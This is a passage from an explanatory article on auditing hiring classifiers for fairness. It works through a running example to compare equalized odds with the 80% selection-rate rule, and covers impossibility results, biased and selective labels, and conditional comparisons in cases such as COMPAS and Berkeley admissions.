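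No method gives a reliable ratio for a group that is too small. Ferrara and colleagues calculate that if a classifier rejects 90% of people overall, a group whose members are all rejected must have at least 35 members for the result to be statistically significant. At that overall rate, the chance that 35 people would all be rejected anyway is about 2.5%. But Lum and colleagues warn that leaving small groups out of an audit may marginalize them further. An auditor can leave such groups out of the ratio but still publish their counts, marked as too few to judge, and can combine several years of decisions if the classifier has not changed.

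*On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) goes further and recommends replacing ratios and differences with each group's own rate and its confidence interval. For Screener 2, that would look like this:

| Rate | Group A | 95% interval | Group B | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 45% (450 of 1,000) | 42% to 48% | 38% (380 of 1,000) | 35% to 41% |
| TPR | 80% (400 of 500) | 76% to 84% | 60% (180 of 300) | 54% to 66% |
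| FPR | 10% (50 of 500) | 7% to 13% | 28.6% (200 of 700) | 25% to 32% |

Each interval is the rate plus or minus 1.96 × √(rate × (1 – rate) ÷ number of people). A reader with this table can calculate either ratio, count rejections instead of selections, and see how many people each figure describes. The ratio is still a useful summary, particularly where a rule such as New York City's requires it. But readers should not judge a gap by whether two intervals overlap. The housing article shows that this check is stricter than a direct test of the difference, so two intervals can overlap even when the gap is statistically significant.

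## What one ratio implies about the other

Screener 1 has an equalized odds ratio of 1.00 but fails the 80% rule, while Screener 2 has an equalized odds ratio of 0.35 and passes. The two measures can disagree this much because a group's selection rate depends on its base rate as well as on how the screener treats qualified and unqualified people. Someone who knows the equalized odds ratio, the base rates and one group's error rates can calculate the lowest possible selection-rate ratio. The reverse calculation is impossible because a selection-rate ratio is compatible with any equalized odds ratio.

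### How base rates affect selection rates

Everyone a classifier selects is either qualified or unqualified, so a group's selection rate is

selection rate = base rate × TPR + (1 – base rate) × FPR

Screener 1 selects 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 10% = 45% of group A and 0.3 × 80% + 0.7 × 10% = 31% of group B. These rates differ only because the base rate is 50% in group A and 30% in group B.

The formula can also be written as FPR + J × base rate, where J is TPR – FPR. J is 1 for a perfect classifier and 0 for one that selects qualified and unqualified people equally often. If a classifier satisfies equalized odds, both groups have the same FPR and the same J, so

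selection-rate ratio = (FPR + J × base rate of B) ÷ (FPR + J × base rate of A)

where B is the group with the lower base rate. For Screener 1, that is (0.10 + 0.70 × 0.3) ÷ (0.10 + 0.70 × 0.5) = 0.31 ÷ 0.45 = 0.69.

If the FPR is 0, J cancels out and the ratio equals the ratio of the base rates, which is 0.60 in the example. If J is 0, the ratio is 1. Any other classifier that satisfies equalized odds and does better than chance falls between these limits. Its exact position depends on how many times larger the TPR is than the FPR:

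| Classifier, with the same rates in both groups | TPR | FPR | TPR ÷ FPR | Selection rates, A and B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 0% | – | 50% and 30% | 0.60 |
| Screener 1 | 80% | 10% | 8 | 45% and 31% | 0.69 |
| Screener 1, with half its shortlist removed at random | 40% | 5% | 8 | 22.5% and 15.5% | 0.69 |
| A more lenient screener | 80% | 40% | 2 | 60% and 52% | 0.87 |
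| A lottery | 30% | 30% | 1 | 30% and 30% | 1.00 |

The better a classifier is at telling qualified people from unqualified ones, the lower its selection-rate ratio.

Equalized odds also limits the difference between selection rates. That difference equals J times the difference between the base rates, so it can't exceed the base-rate difference, which is 20 percentage points in the example. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (Zhao, Coston and colleagues, 2019) proves this to show that its method of training models to satisfy equalized odds would not make selection rates more unequal than a perfect classifier would. Removing half of Screener 1's shortlist at random halves the difference from 14 points to 7 but leaves the ratio at 0.69.

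### When both comparisons can be exactly equal

Bargh and colleagues prove that a classifier can satisfy equalized odds and also have equal selection rates only if the base rates are equal or the TPR equals the FPR. The proof takes one step. Under equalized odds, subtracting one group's selection rate from the other's gives

difference in selection rates = difference in base rates × (TPR – FPR)

The left side is zero only if one of the two factors on the right is zero. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (2018) credits an earlier version of this result to Barocas and colleagues. The result holds whatever causes the base rates to differ, and even if the labels are wrong.

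A classifier whose TPR equals its FPR is no better than chance. In one version of the hypothetical bank described by Bargh and colleagues, the classifier preselects 600 of the 2,000 experienced workers who would repay and 1,200 of the 4,000 who would not. Among young workers, it preselects 60 of the 200 who would repay and 540 of the 1,800 who would not. Every rate is 30%, so both ratios are 1, even though the classifier does no better than choosing applicants at random.

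Bargh and colleagues also work in the opposite direction, starting from equal selection rates. Suppose the bank preselects 30% of each group. The higher a group's FPR, the lower its TPR must be to keep the total at 30%, and its possible pairs of rates form a straight line on a graph. The slope depends on the group's base rate, so when base rates differ, the two groups' lines cross only where the TPR and FPR are both 30%. At any other point, at least one of the rates must differ between the groups. For example, if the bank preselected 70% of the people who would repay in each group, it would have to preselect 10% of the experienced workers who would not repay and 26% of the young ones.

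They conclude that when base rates differ, a classifier can satisfy both conditions only by selecting at random. This applies to exact equality, which neither US law nor most audits require.

### How much the 80% rule relaxes the conflict

A perfect classifier passes the 80% rule if the lower base rate is at least 80% of the higher one (counting exactly 0.8 as a pass). Under the same condition, every other better-than-chance classifier that satisfies equalized odds also passes, because its selection rate ratio is at least as high as the perfect classifier's. If group B had 400 qualified applicants instead of 300, Screener 1 would pass the rule with a selection rate ratio of 0.84, and its equalized odds ratio would be 1.00.

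With 300 qualified applicants in group B, the base-rate ratio is only 0.60, so passing depends on the classifier. Setting the ratio formula to 0.8 or more gives the condition

TPR ÷ FPR ≤ 1 + 0.2 ÷ (0.8 × base rate of A – base rate of B)

which is 1 + 0.2 ÷ 0.1 = 3 in the example. A screener that satisfies equalized odds passes the 80% rule only if it selects qualified people no more than three times as often as unqualified ones. Screener 1 selects them eight times as often.

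To meet the 80% rule while keeping equalized odds, the company could hold the TPR at 80% and raise the FPR in both groups from 10% to about 27%. This would add 200 unqualified people to the shortlist, 83 from group A and 117 from group B, and the share of the shortlist that is qualified would fall from 84% to 67%. Alternatively, the company could keep the FPR at 10%, cut the TPR to 30%, and reject 400 more qualified people. Equalized odds is easier to combine with the 80% rule than with exactly equal selection rates, but when base rates are this far apart, an accurate screener still can't satisfy both equalized odds and the 80% rule.

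Matsui Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, extend the result to classifiers that satisfy neither condition exactly. For a yes-or-no decision, their theorem becomes

selection-rate gap + larger of the TPR and FPR gaps ≥ base-rate gap × |TPR – FPR|

where the TPR and FPR on the right can be those of either group. The gaps are differences, not ratios. For Screener 1, the left side is 14 + 0 points and the right side is 20 × 0.70 = 14 points, so its gaps are as small as they can be for a screener that accurate. Screener 2 has gaps of 7 and 20 points, a total of 27, although its J is the same as Screener 1's in group A and lower in group B. Base rates alone therefore can't explain Screener 2's unequal treatment.

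The theorem also implies that a screener with a J of 0.70 and equal selection rates must have a TPR or FPR gap of at least 14 points. For example, a screener could keep group A's TPR of 80% and FPR of 10% and have a TPR of 94% and an FPR of 24% in group B. It would select 45% of each group, but its equalized odds ratio would be 0.42.

Matsui Smola and Smola show that a classifier can reach the limit by starting from equalized odds and giving a random share of people the same decision. That decision affects the selection-rate ratio used in the 80% rule. If the company shortlisted one applicant in five at random and used Screener 1 for the rest, the ratio would rise from 0.69 to 0.80, but if it rejected one in five at random instead, the ratio would stay at 0.69.

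### What passing one test guarantees about the other

Suppose the equalized odds ratio is at least some value *t*. Group B's TPR is then at least *t* times group A's, and the same is true of its FPR. Group B's selection rate is a weighted average of its own TPR and FPR, so it is at least *t* times the rate it would have if the classifier treated its members exactly like those of group A. Dividing by group A's selection rate gives

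selection-rate ratio ≥ t × (FPR of A + J of A × base rate of B) ÷ (FPR of A + J of A × base rate of A)

This holds if B has the lower base rate and the classifier selects qualified people at least as often as unqualified ones in both groups. (If group B has the higher selection rate, the ratio is at least *t*, which is a stronger guarantee.)

With group A's rates from the example, the fraction after *t* is 0.69, so an equalized odds ratio of 0.8 guarantees only that the selection-rate ratio is at least 0.55. A screener that selected 64% of qualified people and 8% of unqualified people in group B would have that minimum ratio. If the base rates were equal, the fraction would be 1, and any classifier with an equalized odds ratio of at least 0.8 would pass the 80% rule. The actual selection-rate ratio can be far above the guaranteed minimum. For Screener 2, the minimum is 0.24 and the actual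 ratio is 0.84.

Passing the 80% rule guarantees nothing about the equalized odds ratio. Rivas and Frank (2026) prove this in *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget* with an extreme case. Half of each group is qualified. The classifier selects only the qualified people in group A and only the unqualified people in group B, and it selects all of them in each case. It therefore selects 50% of both groups, so the selection-rate ratio is 1.00. The TPR is 100% in group A and 0% in group B, so the equalized odds ratio is 0. Unequal base rates don't explain this failure, because the two groups have the same base rate.

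Rivas and Frank also split the selection-rate gap into three parts:

| Part of the gap between A and B, in percentage points | Screener 1 | Screener 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate of A × (TPR of A – TPR of B) | 0 | 10.0 |
| (1 – base rate of A) × (FPR of A – FPR of B) | 0 | –9.3 |
| (Base rate of A – base rate of B) × (TPR of B – FPR of B) | 14.0 | 6.3 |
| Total selection-rate gap | 14.0 | 7.0 |

For Screener 2, the first two parts almost cancel out. The split depends on which group takes which role in the formula. If the auditor swaps the two groups, the parts become 6, –13 and 14 points. The total is still 7, but the part due to base rates more than doubles. An auditor who attributes part of a gap to base rates should therefore say which group's rates the calculation used.

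When base rates differ, bringing selection rates closer together can reverse the gap in TPR. If the total in the table is zero and the classifier is better than chance in group B, the third part is positive. The other two parts must then have a negative sum, so group B has a higher TPR, a higher FPR or both.

Rivas and Frank saw this happen with 45,222 US census records. They trained models to predict who earned more than $50,000, which fewer women than men did, and set five progressively stricter limits on the gap between men's and women's average predicted probabilities. In a simple linear model, the selection-rate gap fell from 15.4 points to 0.3, while the TPR gap went from 9.8 points in men's favour to 19.9 points in women's favour. These figures are averages of three runs on inputs that the researchers had altered slightly to cause mistakes, because they were also studying resistance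 to such attacks. The TPR gap reversed direction in 18 of the 24 combinations of model, run and attack strength, but not always at the same limit. A developer who checked only whether the selection rates were converging would not notice the reversal.

### The conflict with scores that mean the same in every group

Subgroup calibration, one of the measurements that Raghavan and Kim would add to audits, is also called calibration within groups. If a score is calibrated in this way, 70% of the people in each group who score 0.7 are qualified. The closest equivalent for a yes-or-no decision is equal precision, also called predictive parity.

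The conflict between this condition and equal error rates became famous because of COMPAS, a program that scores US defendants' risk of reoffending. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica reported that among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been labeled high-risk. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a high-risk label was equally accurate for both groups. Both were right about the numbers. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, explained why with a formula that follows from the confusion table:

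FPR = base rate ÷ (1 – base rate) × (1 – precision) ÷ precision × TPR

If two groups have the same precision and the same TPR but different base rates, their FPRs must differ. In the data Chouldechova used, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. With equal precision and equal TPRs, the FPR would be 1.6 times as high for black defendants. The positive label is reoffending, so the higher FPR is a burden.

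Equalizing Screener 1's precision between the groups would lower both ratios. Its precision is 89% in group A and 77% in group B. To raise group B's precision to 89% while still shortlisting 240 of its qualified applicants, the company would have to cut the number of unqualified applicants it shortlists from 70 to 30. Group B's FPR would then be 4.3%, the equalized odds ratio would drop from 1.00 to 0.43, and the selection-rate ratio would drop from 0.69 to 0.60, the ratio of the base rates. A group's selection rate equals its base rate × TPR ÷ precision, so if two groups have equal TPRs and equal precision, their selection-rate ratio equals the ratio of their base rates. As *Fairness Metrics* (2020) points out, equal precision is compatible with equal opportunity, but the FPRs may have to be far apart.

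Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores. They asked whether a calibrated score could also give qualified people the same average score in both groups, and unqualified people the same average score in both groups. In the running example, the argument goes as follows:

1. Call the average score of unqualified people *x* and that of qualified people *y*.
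2. If a score is calibrated, the scores in a group add up to the number of qualified people in it.
3. For group A, this means 500*x* + 500*y* = 500, so *y* = 1 – *x*.
4. For group B, it means 700*x* + 300*y* = 300. Substituting 1 – *x* for *y* gives 400*x* = 0.
5. Therefore *x* = 0 and *y* = 1, which means that the score predicts perfectly.

If the base rates are equal, the two equations are identical and have many solutions. Otherwise, only a perfect score satisfies all the conditions.

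*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) illustrates the choice this creates, using a calibrated score and base rates of 50% in group A and 30% in group B. With a cut-off of 0.50 for both groups, precision is similar (73% and 69%), but the TPRs are 72% and 47% and the FPRs are 27% and 9%. If this were a shortlisting tool, its equalized odds ratio would be 0.35 and its selection-rate ratio 0.42. Lowering the cut-off for group B to 0.30 makes the TPRs and FPRs almost equal and raises the selection-rate ratio to 0.83. The tool then passes the 80% rule because the score is not very accurate, so the TPR is less than three times the FPR. But precision for group B falls to 54%. An applicant from group B who scores 0.40 is also shortlisted while one from group A with the same score, and so the same chance of being qualified, is not, which is the unfairness that Guion objected to in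 1966.

Matsui Smola and Smola prove that each pair of the three criteria conflicts when base rates differ:

| Criteria that a score satisfies | What must then be true |
|---|---|
| Equal selection rates and equal error rates at every cut-off | The score reveals nothing about who is qualified |
| Equal error rates at every cut-off and the same meaning in every group | The score predicts perfectly |
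| Equal selection rates at every cut-off and the same meaning in every group | No such score exists |

These results concern exact equality. Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that a score can come very close to satisfying their conditions only if it is nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal, but they did not explore larger tolerances. Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, examined such tolerances for precision, FPR and false negative rate (the share of qualified people rejected). They argue that practitioners rarely need exact equality and may accept differences of 2, 5 or even 10 percentage points. Both in calculations and on five real data sets, they found many models that satisfied all three conditions within small tolerances despite moderate differences in base rates. Such models were often easier to find when there were few places to fill.

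Their tolerances are differences, though, and a model with small differences between groups can still have low ratios. Suppose Screener 1 shortlisted 42 of the 700 unqualified applicants in group B instead of 70. The TPR would still be 80% in both groups, the FPRs would be 10% and 6%, and precision would be 89% and 85%. Each measure would differ by less than five points between the groups, but the equalized odds ratio would be 0.60 and the selection-rate ratio 0.63.

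## Checking whether the label can be trusted, and what to use if it cannot

The equalized odds ratio is only as reliable as the label it uses. Suppose 500 of group B's 1,000 applicants are really qualified, the same number as in group A, but past managers underrated the group and recorded only 300 of the 500 as qualified. Screener 1 shortlists 240 of those 300. If it shortlists the other 200 at the same 10% rate as everyone else with a negative label, it picks 20 of them. It therefore selects 260 of the 500 qualified people in group B, or 52%, compared with 80% in group A.

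A corrected screener would work equally well in both groups, shortlisting 400 of the 500 truly qualified applicants and 50 of the 500 unqualified ones in each. The table shows how both screeners score against the company's records and against applicants' true qualifications, assuming that the managers missed people at random.

| Screener | Label | TPR, A and B | FPR, A and B | Equalized odds ratio | Selection-rate ratio |
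|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screener 1 | Company's records | 80% and 80% | 10% and 10% | 1.00 | 0.69 |
| Screener 1 | Real qualification | 80% and 52% | 10% and 10% | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Corrected screener | Company's records | 80% and 80% | 10% and 30% | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| Corrected screener | Real qualification | 80% and 80% | 10% and 10% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The company can calculate the equalized odds ratio only from its records, and that ratio would lead it to keep Screener 1 and reject the corrected one. The selection-rate ratio leads to the right decision on both screeners because it does not use the label and because the groups in this example are actually equally qualified.

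An auditor can't see the true labels but can work out how wrong the records would have to be to change the verdict. If the managers missed a share *m* of the qualified people in group B, then

true TPR = (1 – m) × recorded TPR + m × recorded FPR

In the example *m* is 40%, so group B's true TPR is 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 10% = 52%. It falls below four-fifths of group A's once *m* passes 23%, or about 89 missed people on top of the 300 recorded. The auditor can then ask people who know the company whether its managers could have missed that many. The formula assumes that the screener shortlists the missed people at the same rate as others with a negative label. But even if all 70 of the "unqualified" people it shortlists from group B were really qualified, the group's true TPR in the example would be only 62%.

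### Labels that measure the wrong thing

A label can be an accurate record of the wrong outcome. US health systems use commercial software to choose patients for extra care, and one widely used program ranked patients by predicted medical costs. The program automatically enrolled patients above the 97th percentile and referred those above the 55th to their doctors, according to lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare. Using costs as the label would make sense if equally sick patients had the same medical costs.

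Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, compared the program's scores with the health records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients and found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* reported that, among patients the program rated very high-risk, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic illnesses than white patients. Black patients have less access to care, so health systems spend less on them than on equally sick white patients.

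An audit that used cost as the label could easily have missed this, because the program predicted costs equally well for both groups, as *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) notes. The problem appears when medical need is used as the label instead. According to *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, Black patients were less likely to be enrolled than white patients with the same need, which is a gap in TPR. Removing the disparity would have raised the Black share of patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

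The program's manufacturer confirmed the bias on national data for more than 3.5 million patients, then worked with the researchers on a better label. The new label combined predicted costs with the predicted number of active chronic conditions, which reduced the bias by 86% on one measure, according to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*.

Comparing several candidate labels before building a model can reveal such a problem. The 2025 study compared total costs, avoidable costs and active chronic conditions, and found that 1,024 patients, about 3% of its data, were enough to identify the least biased of the three. Researchers already knew the answer in this case, so an auditor may not get such a clear result from unfamiliar data.

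Employers also use proxies for ability, such as appraisal scores, sales figures or length of service. A sales figure can be accurate and still depend on which territory a manager assigned. The auditor should find out what had to happen before someone received a positive label, and whether each step was equally open to both groups.

### Labels that repeat past decisions

If the label is a past hiring decision, it contains the judgment that the audit is supposed to test. Usually nobody knows which rejected applicants should have been hired. Researchers can avoid this problem with an audit study, in which they send employers invented CVs that are alike on average except for the characteristic under test. The groups are equally qualified by design, so a difference in callbacks comes from the employers.

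Sariola, Button and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Fairness*, used an audit study of age discrimination that had sent 40,208 CVs to 13,371 job openings in 11 US cities. Employers called back 19% of the applicants aged about 30 and 14% of those aged about 50 or 65, a selection-rate ratio of 0.75. Sariola and colleagues trained models to predict the callbacks, as a firm might if it wanted to automate its recruiters' decisions, and then repaired the labels as follows:

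1. Train a separate model to predict callbacks from the CV and the applicant's age group.
2. Predict each applicant's chance of a callback twice, once as a younger person and once as an older one. The difference estimates how much age mattered.
3. Change the labels that age seems most likely to have influenced, taking callbacks from younger applicants and giving them to older ones, until both groups have the same callback rate.

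They also tested a common and simpler remedy, which drops randomly chosen older applicants who got no callback until both age groups in the training data have the same callback rate. The table shows the results for one type of model, a random forest. The gap is the younger group's false positive rate minus the older group's, in percentage points, so a positive gap means the model favours younger people.

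| Training data | Labels used in the test | FPR gap |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | +3.8 |
| Callback rates equalized by deletion | Original | –3.1 |
| Callback rates equalized by deletion | Repaired | +4.2 |
| Repaired | Repaired | +1.7 |

The second and third rows describe the same model, which appears to favour older applicants slightly on the original labels but favours younger ones on the repaired labels. A neural network trained the same way had a gap of 9.5 points on the repaired labels. When Sariola and colleagues doubled the employers' discrimination by removing older applicants with callbacks, the random forest's gap was –3.8 points on the original labels and +13.3 on the repaired ones.

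The repaired labels are still estimates, and the model in the last row has an advantage because the same method repaired its training and test labels. The models were also only slightly better than guessing. The reversal is more convincing than the exact gap sizes, because the audit study's design implies the equal callback rates that the repair restores.

A company can run a similar check on a small scale. In the worked example, it could ask assessors to re-rate 100 applicants from group B who were recorded as unqualified. About 29 of them would turn out to be qualified. It could then re-rate 100 such applicants from group A to see whether the managers had made as many mistakes there. The assessors should not see names or other obvious clues to an applicant's group, although they may still guess it from the rest of the CV.

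Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, measured how much damage biased training labels do. In seven standard data sets, they changed some or all of the disadvantaged group's positive training labels to negative and left the test labels alone. On US census income data, changing 20% of women's positive labels widened the TPR gap between men and women from 8 points to 21, and changing all of them widened it to 55. On chest X-rays, the same percentages widened the gap between male and female patients from 1 point to 9 and 48.

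Leaving people out of the training data did much less harm. Removing 80% of the disadvantaged group hardly changed the gap in any data set except the X-rays, where the change was small. Removing the whole group widened it significantly in only two of the eight comparisons. With 20% of the labels changed, models sometimes did better without the group's data, although most of those improvements could have been due to chance. A company that responds to a poor audit by collecting more records of the same kind may therefore gain nothing.

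The effect of the changed labels depended on how easily a model could infer people's groups from the other inputs. Where that was easy, as in the census data, the model learned to score the disadvantaged group lower. On two data sets with weak clues to group membership, even changing every positive label did not widen the gap significantly. On one of these, which covers employment, the gap stayed small because the bad labels lowered the TPR of both groups.

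Companies seldom have separate, trustworthy test labels, so Ceccon and colleagues also propose a check that doesn't need them. They train a model on the data and measure how well it ranks people with positive labels above people with negative ones, within each group and between groups. A much worse result for one group suggests mislabeling. But the check detects erratic mistakes better than consistent ones. If managers always marked down graduates of a certain college, a model could learn that pattern and predict the labels well.

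### Labels that exist only for the people selected

A bank learns whether someone repays only if it lends to them. This problem, known as selective labels, is one reason Raghavan and Kim want to keep comparisons of selection rates. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) prove in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* that the TPR gap is always zero if an auditor calculates it only from people the decision-maker accepted.

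Data on selected people include none of the qualified people whom the classifier rejected. If the company tested only the people whom Screener 2 shortlisted, it would find 400 qualified people in group A and 180 in group B, all of them selected. Both groups would have a TPR and an FPR of 100%, so the equalized odds ratio would be 1.00. Any other screener tested this way would get the same score. An auditor who sees a perfect result should check whether the data include the people whom the classifier rejected.

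A common solution is to train a model on the known labels and use it to predict the missing ones, but this can also hide a gap. Screener 2 rejects 120 qualified people in group B. If the prediction model labels only 45 of them as qualified, the audit will calculate a TPR of 180 ÷ (180 + 45) = 80%, the same as group A's, instead of the true 60%. Valdrighi and colleagues show that the distortion grows with the share of the group that the classifier rejects and with the prediction errors among those people. They warn that a program trained to reduce the measured gap may do so by exploiting these errors, without treating anyone more fairly.

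Their method estimates the errors using accepted people who resemble the rejected ones. It also rewards the program for accepting some people it would otherwise reject, so that the program can learn from them. In simulations partly based on real data, the method did about as well as a program with access to every label.

More simply, an employer can interview a random tenth of the people its screener rejects. For Screener 2, that means 55 people from group A and 62 from group B. The employer would expect to find about 12 qualified people among the 62, which implies about 120 among all 620 and a TPR of 60%. With so few interviews, the estimate could by chance fall anywhere between about 50% and 75%. The 117 interviews would probably reveal a gap as large as Screener 2's, but not a small one.

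### What each measure assumes about the groups

These checks often leave some doubt, and the choice of measure then rests on an assumption. Yeom and Tschantz (2018), in *Discriminative but Not Discriminatory*, set out the assumptions using a framework by Friedler and colleagues, which separates the quality that matters, such as real ability, from the label that stands in for it. The framework has two opposite starting points:

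- "We're All Equal": real ability is distributed in the same way in every group, so any gap between their labels comes from how people measured or recorded it.
- "What You See Is What You Get": each person's label matches their real ability.

Yeom and Tschantz say that a classifier amplifies disparity if the gap between groups' selection rates is larger than the gap in their real ability. A classifier with equal selection rates never does this, because the gap between its selection rates is zero. If the groups are equal in ability, a perfect classifier also has equal selection rates, so requiring them does not exclude it. Equalized odds has the same two advantages if the label is right, but if the label is wrong, a classifier can satisfy equalized odds and still amplify disparity. Screener 1 does so in the worked example, where the gap between selection rates is 14 points and the gap in real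 ability is zero.

Wrongly assuming that the groups are equally qualified also leads to errors. If the true shares of qualified people differ by *d*, a classifier that selects both groups at the same rate can have an average accuracy across the two groups of at most 1 – *d* ÷ 2. With 50% and 30% qualified, the limit is 90%.

Yeom and Tschantz doubt that either assumption often holds in practice. They propose choosing a number *α* between 0 and 1 for the share of the gap in labels that is real, and then requiring that

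selection-rate gap ≤ α × base-rate gap

The base rates in the company's records differ by 20 points. Screener 1, with a selection-rate gap of 14 points, passes if *α* is at least 0.7. Screener 2, with a gap of 7 points, passes if *α* is at least 0.35. The formula does not account for who was selected, so it favours Screener 2 despite its poor treatment of qualified people in group B. The formula is more useful for stating a disagreement, because two people arguing about Screener 1 can each say how much of the 20-point gap they think is real. Blind re-rating can give them some evidence. If it showed that the managers had missed about 100 qualified people in group B and none in group A, the real gap would be 10 points and *α* would be 0.5.

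### Do measures that use the label preserve inequality?

Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell object to using equalized odds by default. In *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning* (2021), they call a measure "bias preserving" if a classifier that reproduces the labels exactly always satisfies it. Equalized odds and equal opportunity are bias preserving, while equal selection rates are "bias transforming". They argue that European non-discrimination law aims to reduce existing inequality as well as prevent new discrimination, so anyone who chooses a bias-preserving measure for a decision such as hiring should have to justify it.

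Hardt and colleagues see the same property as an advantage, because they think a fairness test should not penalize perfect predictions. The dispute is about whether the labels are good enough to reproduce. A program that copied the biased managers' decisions in the worked example would shortlist 500 people from group A and 300 from group B and have an equalized odds ratio of 1.00.

The objection also applies to some accurate labels. Matt Kusner and Joshua Loftus give an example in a 2020 *Nature* article, reprinted in Stoyanovich and Wood's course reader *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*. Employers who discriminate against disabled people make it harder for them to repay loans. A bank with correct repayment records can satisfy equal opportunity even though that discrimination has kept some people from repaying.

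Defenders of label-based measures reply that equal selection rates ignore real differences in skill or need. Yeom and Tschantz give the example of a model that predicts physical strength, which would be too inaccurate to use if it had to select men and women at equal rates. According to Fairlearn, comparing selection rates makes sense if the data misrepresent the world or accurately describe an unjust one, but the result may mean little otherwise.

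In the health program, Black patients were 12% of the patients studied and 17.7% of those selected for extra help, so white patients were selected at only about 0.65 times the rate of Black patients. An auditor who applied the 80% rule would have concluded that the program disadvantaged white patients. Equal selection rates would have cut the Black share of those selected to 12%, when the patients' illnesses justified 46.5%. Applying a "bias transforming" measure such as the 80% rule can therefore make an existing inequality worse.

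The selection-rate ratio gives the right warning in the worked example because the groups are equally qualified, and the wrong one in the health program because the groups' needs differ. Bargh and colleagues sensibly recommend checking whether base rates differ before relying on selection rates, but base rates are calculated from the labels, so anyone who doubts the labels has to check them first.

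### Comparing people who meet the same requirements

An auditor can also compare selection rates only among people who meet a stated requirement, such as holding a licence. Computer scientists call equal rates among these people conditional statistical parity. Unlike the label, the requirement can be checked before the employer decides, so the comparison doesn't depend on later performance and can include rejected applicants.

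US courts use a similar idea. In *Hazelwood School District v. United States* (1977), the government accused a school district near St. Louis of discriminating against Black teachers. The trial court had compared the district's teachers with its pupils, but the Supreme Court held that the proper comparison was with qualified teachers in the relevant labour market. Over two years, 15 of the 405 teachers the district hired were Black, or 3.7%. The choice of market was crucial because Black people made up 15.4% of teachers in the area if it included the city of St. Louis, but 5.7% without it. The Court sent the case back for the trial court to decide which figure to use.

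The Supreme Court applied the same principle in *Wards Cove*, the salmon cannery case. It reasoned that most cannery workers were not qualified to be, for example, electricians or engineers, so the nonwhite share of cannery workers was the wrong benchmark for those jobs.

The best-known example of a conditional comparison comes from graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, in 1973. The university admitted 44% of 8,442 male applicants and 35% of 4,321 female ones, a ratio just under 0.8. The table gives the figures for six majors, from DePaul University's *Gender Bias in Berkeley Grad School Admissions* and University of Pennsylvania's *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?*

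| Major | Applicants | Women among them | Men admitted | Women admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 933 | 108 | 62% | 82% |
| B | 585 | 25 | 63% | 68% |
| C | 918 | 593 | 37% | 34% |
| D | 792 | 375 | 33% | 35% |
| E | 584 | 393 | 28% | 24% |
| F | 714 | 341 | 6% | 7% |

Overall, the six majors admitted 44.5% of the men and 30.4% of the women, a ratio of 0.68. Yet women had the higher admission rate in four of the six, and the only major with a ratio below 0.8 was A, where men had the lower rate. Most of the men applied to A and B, which admitted most of their applicants, while most of the women applied to more competitive majors. If men and women had applied to the six majors in the same proportions, and each major had kept its admission rates, they would have admitted 39% of the men and 43% of the women. Across the whole university, only four of 85 departments showed a bias against women,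 and six against men.

In *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (2021), Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell recommend this kind of comparison for European discrimination cases and call it conditional demographic disparity. Demographic disparity is a group's share of the people rejected minus its share of the people accepted. Amazon's SageMaker Clarify, a toolkit for auditing models, calculates this within each category and averages the results, weighted by category size. For the six Berkeley majors combined, women were 46% of those rejected and 32% of those admitted, a disparity of 14 points. The weighted average across the majors is about –2 points, slightly in women's favour.

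The Berkeley figures partly clear the departments' admissions committees of bias, but they don't explain why women applied to the more competitive departments or why those departments had so few places. Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell, who published the analysis in 1975, suspected that women's upbringing and schooling had steered them towards crowded and poorly funded fields. A comparison that conditions on a variable, such as department, doesn't show why the groups differ on that variable.

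The same thing can happen with a requirement that an employer chooses. Suppose that Screener 1 shortlists only people with a professional licence, which 600 applicants in group A and 450 in group B hold. Among licence holders, it selects 75% of group A and 69% of group B, a ratio of 0.92. The company could report that figure instead of 0.69. But the shares of applicants with a licence are 60% and 45%, a ratio of 0.75, and

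0.75 × 0.92 = 0.69

The disparity remains, mostly in the licence requirement, which the conditional comparison does not test. Leaving the requirement untested may be reasonable if the job legally requires a licence. If the company merely prefers applicants to have one, the comparison leaves out the practice that an auditor should examine. In the extreme case, the company could require a passing score on the screener itself. Everyone who met that requirement would be on the shortlist, so the ratio would be 1.00.

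In *Griggs*, the high-school diploma and the test were themselves the discriminatory practices, so a comparison limited to people who met those requirements would have missed the discrimination. The Supreme Court dealt with a similar problem in *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982). Connecticut required candidates for promotion to pass a written exam, and 54% of Black candidates and 80% of white candidates did. The state then promoted a larger share of its Black candidates than of its white ones and argued that the overall result was fair. The Court ruled that Black employees who had failed the exam could still challenge it.

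Auditors also need data on the requirements, which they may not have. *Applied and Filtered* (2026) audits Barcelona's public employment agency without information on candidates' qualifications or experience. It compares outcomes within the categories that were available, and compares the make-up of the candidate pool with the city's labour force by gender, age and region of origin. The second comparison can reveal a group that is missing from the applicants, which neither the selection-rate ratio nor the equalized odds ratio can do.

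If the data exist, an auditor who uses a conditional comparison should report both the ratio of the rates at which the groups meet the requirement and the ratio among the people who meet it. The auditor should also ask the employer for evidence that the job needs the requirement. Each extra requirement leaves smaller groups to compare, so it is better to choose a few requirements before seeing the results.

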